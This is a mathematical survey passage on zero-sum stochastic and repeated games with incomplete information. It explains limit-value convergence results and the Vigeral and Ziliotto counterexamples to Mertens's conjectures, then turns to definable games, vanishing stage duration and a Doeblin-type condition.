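The problem is in the second step, where Laraki replaces u by the limit value of the absorbing game in which both players ignore their private information. Ziliotto (2021), in *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information*, describes Laraki's proof for two informed players as incomplete. The Big Match example above shows what can go wrong. As λ goes to 0, Player 1's optimal strategy tends to Bottom in both states, which reveals nothing. Laraki's inequality would then require the limit to be at most p(1−p). At p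 = 1/2 this bound is 1/4, but the limit is about 0.316.

In the discounted game, Player 1 plays Top in state a with a probability of order λ per stage. This probability tends to 0 as λ does, but over about 1/λ stages he is quite likely to play Top, and when he does, he reveals the state completely. We can ignore such a rare action if the state is fixed, because it affects the payoff of only one stage, but in an absorbing game it determines all later payoffs.

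To account for rare actions, the limiting equation needs a derivative with respect to the belief. Give states a and b weights x and y that need not add up to 1, and let W(x,y) be the corresponding limit value, (x+y)·lim v_λ(x/(x+y)). At each stage, Player 1 uses a weight λα of state a on Top. After dividing by λ, the recursion becomes

W = max over α of { min(α, y) − α·∂W/∂x }.

The last term is the future value lost by using weight on Top. The best choice is α = y, which gives W = y − y·∂W/∂x. With W(0,y) = 0, the solution is W = y·(1 − e^(−x/y)), which is the limit found above.

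Rosenberg had already proved in 2000, using the operator approach, that the values converge in absorbing games with one informed player. This approach accounts for rare actions by restricting the opponent's strategies. In the example, Player 1 must play Bottom in the derived game. Player 2 may play Left with probability at most exp(−p/(1−p)), since otherwise Player 1 could raise the level by playing Top in state a. The stage payoff is then (1−p)·(1 − exp(−p/(1−p))), which equals the level, so the derived value is 0. Laraki notes that Rosenberg's theorem extends by induction to irreversible games with one informed player, but it gives no formula for the limit. Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille also proved convergence for recursive games with one informed player. The maxmin and minmax exist in these games too, but they can differ.

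### Private states that change on their own

The state can also change without either player influencing it. In Renault's *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side*, the state follows a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Player 1 sees each new state, and Player 2 sees only the moves. The main difference from the fixed-state case is that Player 1 can use information without revealing anything of lasting value.

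Suppose the coin-toss payoffs apply without absorption and a new toss picks the state at every stage. Player 1 can then always play the row that fits the state and earn 1/2 per stage instead of 1/4, because Player 2 learns nothing about later states from Player 1's row.

Now suppose that the state stays the same with probability 2/3 at each stage. Player 2's information about the current state becomes less useful over time, because the probability of each state at later stages tends to 1/2. As with a fixed state, Player 2 can keep restarting an optimal N-stage strategy, here for the prior 1/2. Player 1 can do the same if he ignores the state for a while before each restart, so that Player 2's belief returns almost to 1/2. Both players can therefore guarantee nearly the infimum of v_N(1/2) over all N, and v_n converges to this infimum.

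With the coin-toss payoffs, the limit is between 1/3 and 5/12. Player 1 can secure 1/3 per stage by always playing the row that fits the state, because Player 2 then assigns probability 2/3 to the state being the same as in the previous stage. The upper bound is v_2(1/2), the average payoff per stage in the two-stage game. In that game, Player 1 does best to reveal the state at once, which gives a total of 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, or 5/12 per stage.

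Some chains also have permanent features. Suppose that a state starting at a or b switches between them with probability 1/3 at each stage, while a state starting at c never changes. Whether the state is c remains important, but whether it was a or b at a given stage soon stops mattering. In a chain that always alternates between two states, the lasting information is which state occurs at odd stages.

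Renault therefore tracks Player 2's belief about the long-run behaviour of the chain, which is a martingale. A strategy of Player 1 is non-revealing if this belief never changes, even if his moves depend on the current state. Let w be the value of the infinite game in which Player 1 may use only such strategies. Then v_n converges to Cav w, evaluated at Player 2's initial belief about the long-run behaviour, and the game has a uniform value. If the state is fixed, a non-revealing strategy cannot depend on it, so w = u. If the chain's long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting state, as in the example with probability 2/3, every strategy is non-revealing. The function w is the value of a dynamic game, and Renault gives a simple example in which he could not compute the limit.

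When each player privately observes one of two independent Markov chains, the limit value of the non-revealing game replaces u in the Mertens-Zamir equations. Gensbittel and Renault (2015), in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on both sides*, describe two main difficulties in the proof. The first is to bound how fast the finite-horizon values of the non-revealing game change with beliefs, independently of the horizon, which is not automatic because the set of non-revealing strategies depends on the beliefs. The second is to combine strategies for separate blocks of stages, which links the non-revealing values to those of the original game.

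### One player controls the state and the information

In Renault's model, Player 2's moves affect neither the state nor his own belief about it. The same can hold when Player 1 controls the state, provided that he also controls what Player 2 learns and is always at least as well informed. We can then summarize the past by Player 2's belief z. If Player 1 does not know the state exactly either, z is Player 2's belief about what Player 1 believes. The recursion is

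n·v_n(z) = max over x of { min over y of g(z,x,y) + (n−1)·E v_{n−1}(z′) },

where the distribution of the next belief z′ depends on x but not on y. Player 2 can do no better than minimize the current payoff, so Player 1 in effect faces a one-player problem on the set of beliefs. For each x, the right-hand side is linear in the continuation value, so Vigeral's result for games in which one player controls the transitions leaves at most one limit point. Since the set of beliefs is compact and the values change slowly with z, v_n converges. According to *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel proved in 2014 that the values converge in stochastic games with such a more informed controller.

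Sorin's first class of games does not satisfy these conditions. The informed player decides when to end the game, but Player 2's column at the moment of absorption determines the permanent payoff, so Player 2 also influences the state.

### Absorbing games with two informed players

Mertens conjectured that the values converge in all finite stochastic games with signals, and that if one player is better informed than the other, a single strategy lets that player guarantee the limit in all sufficiently long games. Both conjectures are false in general, but Ziliotto proved them for absorbing games in which the players have independent, fixed private information, in a paper that appeared in its final form in 2024. In these games, the values converge even if both players have private information. If only Player 1 does, he can guarantee the limit with a single strategy, as in both of Sorin's Big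 Match papers.

Ziliotto replaces the continuous range of beliefs with a finite grid. Whenever a belief leaves a grid point, a lottery moves it to one of the nearby grid points, with probabilities that keep the average belief unchanged. This produces a stochastic game with finitely many known states and compact action sets. The game has a special semi-algebraic structure for which convergence was already known. Without that structure, such games can fail to have a limit value, as Vigeral's example shows.

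The hard part is showing that the grid game stays close to the original game however many stages the players care about. Ordinary rounding errors could add up without limit over the stages, but with the lottery the errors average to zero. If the grid spacing is h and a belief moves a small distance d away from a grid point, the lottery moves it by about h with probability about d/h, which adds about h·d to the variance of the error. Over the whole game, the variance is therefore about h times the total expected movement of the beliefs. If this total is bounded independently of λ, a sufficiently fine grid works for all small λ.

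The total movement does not always have such a bound. In Zamir's game, where the informed player's long-run advantage is zero, the optimal movement over n stages grows like √n. But Player 1 loses only order 1/√n per stage if he reveals nothing there. Ziliotto proves that players of absorbing games always have nearly optimal strategies with bounded total movement, which he calls concise strategies. These strategies keep the discounted values of the two games close for all small λ, so v_λ converges. Ziliotto's Tauberian theorem then implies that v_n converges to the same limit.

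Most of this proof does not use absorption. Ziliotto conjectures that the proof extends to games where the state has two parts. Both players always observe the first part, which may change in any way. The second part may be hidden, but it never returns to a value it has left. These games include ordinary stochastic games and repeated games with fixed private information. The condition on the second part is not necessary for convergence, since values also converge in Markov chain games, where the hidden state can return to the same value infinitely often.

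## Repeated games whose finite-horizon values do not converge

Mertens made the two conjectures above in 1986, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley. The first was that v_n and v_λ converge to the same limit in every zero-sum repeated game with finitely many states, actions and signals. The second was that this limit equals the maxmin if Player 1 observes everything Player 2 observes.

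Ziliotto disproved both of Mertens's conjectures with a game that has seven states and two actions per player. Vigeral's slightly earlier game has known states but infinitely many actions, so Mertens's conjectures do not cover it. It is a counterexample to a conjecture in Sorin's 2002 textbook that values converge in such games when the action sets are compact and the payoffs and transitions are continuous. The values oscillate for similar reasons in both games.

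### A finite game that depends on a ratio

Vigeral starts from a finite game of Bewley and Kohlberg. It has two active states, one paying 1 and the other −1, and two absorbing states with the same payoffs. In either active state, each player chooses Stay or Quit. If both stay, nothing changes. If exactly one quits, the game moves to the other active state. If both quit, the current payoff becomes permanent with probability p₊ in the state that pays 1 and p₋ in the state that pays −1; otherwise the state stays the same.

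For small λ, both players quit with probability about √(λ/p₊) in the first state and √(λ/p₋) in the second. The probability that the payoff becomes permanent is then about λ per stage in either state. The game leaves the first state with probability about 2√(λ/p₊) per stage and the second with probability about 2√(λ/p₋). It therefore switches many times before it ends, and it spends a share √p₊/(√p₊ + √p₋) of the time in the first state. From either active state, v_λ tends to

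(√p₊ − √p₋)/(√p₊ + √p₋).

This limit depends only on the ratio of p₊ to p₋, which is constant in a finite game. Vigeral let such ratios depend on the actions. More patient players choose smaller actions, so if the ratios keep rising and falling as the actions approach 0, the value does too.

Absorption must happen at a rate of order λ for this to work. If it were much rarer, it would usually come too late to affect the payoff. If it were much more frequent, the game would end almost at once, and the same play would give the same payoff for all small λ.

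### Choosing the values first

In Vigeral's game, each player's action is a number between 0 and 1/16, and payoffs still depend only on the state. He did not choose the transitions and then compute the values. He prescribed the values and solved for the transitions:

v_λ = s(λ) + √λ in the state that pays 1, and v_λ = s(λ) − √λ in the state that pays −1.

He also required the action λ to be optimal for both players at discount rate λ, and to yield the same payoff against every action of the opponent. So if Player 1 plays λ and Player 2 plays μ, Shapley's equation holds at discount rate λ because of Player 1's action and at discount rate μ because of Player 2's. In each active state, this gives two linear equations for two unknowns, the probability of switching and the probability of absorption.

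The solutions are continuous functions with values between 0 and 1/2 if s is continuously differentiable and both |s(λ)| and |λ·s′(λ)| are at most 1/16. The function s need not have a limit at 0. For example, if s(λ) = sin(ln λ)/16, then v_λ keeps oscillating as λ approaches 0.

For the finite-horizon values, Vigeral chose the slower oscillation

s(λ) = sin(ln(−ln λ))/16.

Since λ times the derivative of v_λ tends to 0, the earlier comparison with discounting shows that v_n stays close to v_λ at λ = 1/n. Hence v_n swings between about −1/16 and 1/16. After a peak at n stages, the next trough comes at about n²³ stages. Multiplying every payoff by 16 makes the values swing between −1 and 1.

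By Vigeral's formulas, if both players use the action λ, the probability of absorption is about λ in either active state. The game leaves the state that pays 1 with probability about (1−s)√λ and the state that pays −1 with probability about (1+s)√λ. It therefore spends a share (1+s)/2 of the time in the state that pays 1, so the average payoff is s.

No game with fewer states can have finite-horizon values that fail to converge, because Kohlberg and Neyman's result on non-expansive maps implies that the values converge from at least two starting states, and games with only one active state always have a limit value.

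### Where the algebraic proof breaks down

The algebraic proof for finite games shows that v_λ is semi-algebraic by eliminating the probabilities in the players' mixed actions. With infinitely many actions, this conclusion can fail for two reasons.

One reason is that there may be infinitely many unknowns to eliminate. This is not a problem in Vigeral's game, where each player can play optimally without randomizing. The other reason, which does matter there, is that the transition functions are not semi-algebraic, because they contain an infinitely oscillating function of the actions. In a finite game the transition probabilities are polynomials in the mixed actions, so they cannot contain such a function.

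The transitions in Vigeral's game behave like square roots near 0, but this lack of smoothness is not why the values fail to converge. Relabelling the actions, for example by writing each as a high power of a new variable, makes the transitions as smooth as one likes without changing any value.

### Seven states and a coin

Ziliotto's game has only two actions, Continue and Quit. Both players see every move and receive the same public signal after each stage, so they always share the same belief about the state. The payoff is 0 in three states and 1 in the other four. The players always know which payoff applies, and only one of them has a real choice at any stage. Player 1 moves when the payoff is 0, and Player 2 moves when it is 1. Each would like to leave, but quitting is dangerous in some states:

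| State | Payoff | Who moves | Quit leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-unsafe | 0 | Player 1 | 0-end |
| 0-safe | 0 | Player 1 | 1-unsafe |
| 1-unsafe | 1 | Player 2 | 1-end |
| 1-middle | 1 | Player 2 | 1-end |
| 1-safe | 1 | Player 2 | 0-unsafe |
| 0-end | 0 | Nobody | Absorbing |
| 1-end | 1 | Nobody | Absorbing |

If Player 1 continues, the public signal is a fair coin toss. After tails, the state is 0-unsafe. After heads, a 0-safe state stays 0-safe, and a 0-unsafe state becomes 0-safe with probability 1/2. Each head therefore halves the probability that quitting is unsafe, and each tail resets it to 1. When the current run of heads has length a, this probability is 2^(−a).

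As before, tails on Player 2's coin leads to 1-unsafe. Heads leads from 1-unsafe to 1-middle, where quitting is as bad as in 1-unsafe. Another head leads from 1-middle to 1-safe with probability 3/4 and back to 1-unsafe with probability 1/4. The risk of quitting therefore falls only with every second head, but then by a factor of four.

Choosing when to quit thus amounts to choosing a probability of absorption. Player 1 can choose any of the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while Player 2 can choose only from 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. The two players otherwise face the same problem.

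### The best risk and the nearest grid point

A smaller risk takes longer to reach. A fair coin needs 2^(a+1) − 2 tosses on average to produce a heads in a row, so reaching the risk r takes about 2/r stages. With discounting, this delay uses up a share of about 2λ/r of the remaining payoff. The total loss from one visit to the states a player wants to leave is therefore about

r + 2λ/r.

This is smallest at r = √(2λ), where both terms are equal and the loss is 2√(2λ).

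Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses that result from the two players' choices, and let X be Player 1's expected discounted payoff when the state is 1-unsafe. When the state is 0-unsafe, he expects (1−L₁)X. From 1-unsafe, he collects 1 per stage until Player 2 quits, and forever if the quitting fails, so

X = L₂ + (1−L₂)(1−L₁)X.

For small losses, X is close to L₂/(L₁+L₂). Each player therefore does best to minimize his own loss, whatever the other does.

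Suppose first that λ = 2^(−4m−1) for a whole number m. Then the ideal risk √(2λ) is 2^(−2m), which is on both lists, so the losses are equal and v_λ tends to 1/2 along these discount rates.

Now suppose that λ = 2^(−4m−3). The ideal risk is 2^(−2m−1), which only Player 1 can choose. Player 2 has to take twice or half that risk, and either choice gives a loss of (2 + 1/2)·√(2λ), compared with 2√(2λ) for Player 1. Along these rates v_λ tends to

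2.5/(2 + 2.5) = 5/9.

For instance, v_λ is about 0.50 when λ is one in 2 million, 0.56 at one in 8 million, and 0.50 again at one in 34 million. Dividing λ by 16 divides the ideal risk by four. This is exactly one step along Player 2's list and two steps along Player 1's, so the pattern repeats forever. On a logarithmic scale in λ, v_λ stays near 1/2 for half of each cycle, while both players choose the same risk. In the other half, it rises to 5/9 and falls back.

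The runs of heads can produce infinitely many beliefs, so the algebraic proof does not apply, as in the Big Match with hidden payoffs. The lists of risks have the same role as the oscillating transitions in Vigeral's game.

### Both conjectures fail

The first conjecture is false because v_λ does not converge. The second fails in the same game. The players have the same information, so each observes everything the other observes, and the second conjecture would then require v_λ to converge to the maxmin.

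The second conjecture also fails when one player is strictly better informed. Ziliotto gives a variant with five states in which Player 2 sees the state and Player 1 sees only the moves. Only one active state now has payoff 1, and both players mix their actions there as in Bewley and Kohlberg's game, so they can adjust the switching probability continuously. In the states with payoff 0, Player 1 still has to choose from a list of risks, and v_λ again fails to converge.

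The construction also works without signals. In another variant, the players observe only past moves, and their actions replace the coin. One player chooses Top or Bottom, and the other chooses Left or Right. Top with Left, or Bottom with Right, counts as heads in some states and as tails in others. Either player can make heads and tails equally likely by choosing each action with probability 1/2.

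The same idea gives a simpler game with known states and compact action sets. In the state that pays 0, Player 1 chooses a number x between 0 and 1. With probability x² the payoff stays 0 forever, and with probability x − x² the game moves to the state that pays 1. In that state, Player 2 makes the same kind of choice, but only from 0, 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. Again v_λ oscillates between 1/2 and 5/9. Vigeral had asked whether a compact game must have a limit value if a single player controls each state, and this example shows that it need not.

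### From discounted to finite-horizon values

In an n-stage game, the ideal risk rises as fewer stages remain, because a player with m stages left is about as patient as one with discount rate 1/m. This rise could average out the oscillation. To rule that out, Ziliotto spreads the available risks further apart. For each whole number r, he adds states like 1-middle, so that Player 1 needs r heads to lower his risk by a factor of 2^r, and Player 2 needs 2r heads to lower his by a factor of 4^r. The case r = 1 is the original game.

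When both players can choose the ideal risk, v_λ is still close to 1/2. When only Player 1 can, Player 2 misses it by a factor of 2^r, and v_λ tends to

(2^r + 2^(−r))/(2^r + 2^(−r) + 2).

This is 5/9 for r = 1, about 0.94 for r = 5, and almost exactly 1 for r = 20. The swings are larger than in the original game, but λ changes by a factor of 4^r between a low point and the next peak, and v_λ is nearly constant around each low point and peak.

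As before, let w_m be the value of v_λ at λ = 1/m. If we start the earlier comparison at some horizon n₀ instead of at the first stage, we get

‖v_n − w_n‖ ≤ n₀/n + Σ_{m=n₀}^{n−1} ‖w_{m+1} − w_m‖.

Suppose r is even and w_n is at a peak. Ziliotto takes n₀ = n/2^(r/2−1), so that the first term is 2^(1−r/2). Over this range, he shows that the slope of v_λ is at most 2^(−r/2)/λ and bounds the sum by 2^(1−r/2)·(r/2−1). For r = 20, the two terms add up to less than 0.02. At the low points, the sum tends to 0 as n grows, leaving only the first term, about 0.002.

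With r = 20, v_n therefore keeps returning to about 1/2 and to above 0.98, and n must grow by a factor of about a trillion to move from one to the other. During most of an n-stage game, the number of remaining stages is within a modest factor of n, so the change in remaining stages hardly affects the choice between risks that are so far apart.

By Ziliotto's later Tauberian theorem, v_n also fails to converge in the original seven-state game, since v_λ would otherwise have to converge too.

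### Games whose data cannot oscillate

If infinite oscillation in the transitions causes the problem, excluding it should restore convergence. *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral, 2013) excludes such oscillation using o-minimal structures, which generalize semi-algebraic sets. An o-minimal structure is a family of subsets of the line, the plane and higher-dimensional spaces. It contains all solution sets of polynomial equations and is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products with the line and projections. Its only subsets of the line are finite unions of points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph belongs to the family.

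The condition on subsets of the line excludes sin(ln λ) near 0, as in the semi-algebraic case. It also excludes Player 2's action set in Ziliotto's compact game, since the points 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on do not form a finite union of points and intervals. But it still allows much more than polynomials. For example, one structure that satisfies it contains the exponential function and the restriction of the sine function to every bounded interval.

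Suppose there are finitely many known states and the Shapley operator Ψ is definable. The equation for v_λ then makes v_λ definable as a function of λ. Every definable function of one variable is monotone on each of finitely many intervals, so v_λ is eventually monotone in every state as λ goes to 0. Since it is bounded, it converges and has finite total variation. The results for finite stochastic games then imply that v_n converges to the same limit and that the game has a uniform value. If no definable function grows faster than every power, the error term is at most of order n^(−θ) for some θ > 0.

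Definable payoffs and transitions do not obviously make Ψ definable, because its formula contains mixed actions over infinite sets. Bolte and colleagues prove that Ψ is definable for separable games, where the payoffs and transitions are finite sums of products of a function of one player's action and a function of the other's. A mixed action then affects the payoffs and transitions only through finitely many averages. If the transitions are polynomials in actions x and y, for example, they depend only on the averages of finitely many powers of x and y. Games in which one player has finitely many actions are also separable.

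The transitions matter more for convergence than the payoffs. If the transitions are separable and definable and the action sets are compact, the game has a uniform value for every continuous payoff function. This is because polynomials can approximate the payoff function, and changing all payoffs by at most ε changes the values by at most ε. The effect of a small change in the transitions has no such bound, because it can accumulate over a long game.

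Bolte and colleagues left open whether the Shapley operator of every definable game is definable, possibly in a larger structure. They found a game with semi-algebraic data whose operator is not semi-algebraic but is definable in a larger structure.

### Shorter stages

Another way to change the problem is to let the players act more often. In a game with stage duration h, they act at times 0, h, 2h and so on, and both the payoff of a stage and the probability of leaving a state are proportional to h. As h goes to 0, the game approaches one in continuous time. Sorin proved in 2016 that the values converge as h goes to 0 if the weighting of time stays fixed. His result covers games with known states and games in which the players observe only the moves. Shortening the stages does not make the players more patient, so we still have to let λ go to 0 afterwards.

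When the players know the state, the value with vanishing stages at discount rate λ equals the ordinary discounted value at rate λ/(1+λ), as Novikov (2024) recalls in *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*. Either both values converge as λ goes to 0 or neither does, so Vigeral's game has no limit value even with vanishing stages.

When the state is hidden, the length of the stages can affect whether a limit value exists. Novikov constructed a six-state game, similar to Ziliotto's, that has no limit value with stages of length 1 but has one if the stage duration tends to 0 first. The payoff is −1 in three states and 1 in the other three, and the public signal reveals only the current payoff. Player 1 decides when to leave the states with payoff −1, and Player 2 decides when to leave those with payoff 1.

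While the players wait, each has two actions when the payoff is −1 and three when it is 1. If both mix evenly, their actions match with probability 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. A match makes quitting safer, and a mismatch makes it unsafe again. With stages of length 1, the risk of quitting falls to 2^(−a) for Player 1 and 3^(−a) for Player 2 once the number of consecutive matches reaches a.

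With very short stages, each match or mismatch changes the belief only slightly, and their effects average out. Long lucky runs no longer matter. The probability that quitting is safe rises steadily towards 1/3 for Player 1 and 1/4 for Player 2, but no further. Patient players can wait until it is close to these levels at almost no cost. If x and y are the limit values at the start of a wait by Player 1 and by Player 2, then

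x = (1/3)·y − 2/3 and y = (1/4)·x + 3/4.

The solution is x = −5/11 and y = 7/11, which agrees with Novikov's formula. The best risk no longer depends on λ, which removes the source of oscillation in the values.

### Hidden states with fading memory

Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille proved in 2002 that a finite game with a hidden state and only one player always has a uniform value. With two players, guaranteeing a uniform value requires a condition that excludes examples like Ziliotto's. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) gives such a condition for games in which both players see all moves and the same signals. It adapts Wolfgang Doeblin's classical condition on Markov chains.

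For every ε > 0, there must be a number of stages m and a probability δ > 0 that work for every pair of strategies. They work for a pair if there is a belief b such that, whatever the initial belief, the players' belief after m stages is within ε of b with probability at least δ. Ziliotto's game violates this condition because it has two absorbing states, 0-end and 1-end. Players who know that the state is 0-end will always know it, and the same is true of 1-end.

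Under this condition, the uniform value exists and does not depend on the initial belief, so v_n converges to the same number for every initial belief. The proof replaces the beliefs with a finite grid and a record of recent moves and signals, which gives a finite stochastic game with known states. Chatterjee and colleagues compare this game with the original over long blocks of stages. Near the start of each block, the beliefs in the two games are very likely to become close, whatever the earlier rounding errors. The expected payoffs are nearly the same for the rest of the block, so the errors do not accumulate.

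The condition holds, for example, if every combination of next state and signal has positive probability after every pair of actions in every state. It also holds in games without signals if every sufficiently long sequence of moves brings all initial beliefs close together. Under the condition, an algorithm can approximate the uniform value to any accuracy if one can compute m and δ for each ε, but no algorithm can decide in every such game whether the value exceeds a given number.

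For games with informative signals, Chatterjee and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement that naturally extends the condition on sequences of moves. They showed that it does not guarantee a uniform value by modifying Ziliotto's construction to obtain a game that meets the requirement but has none.
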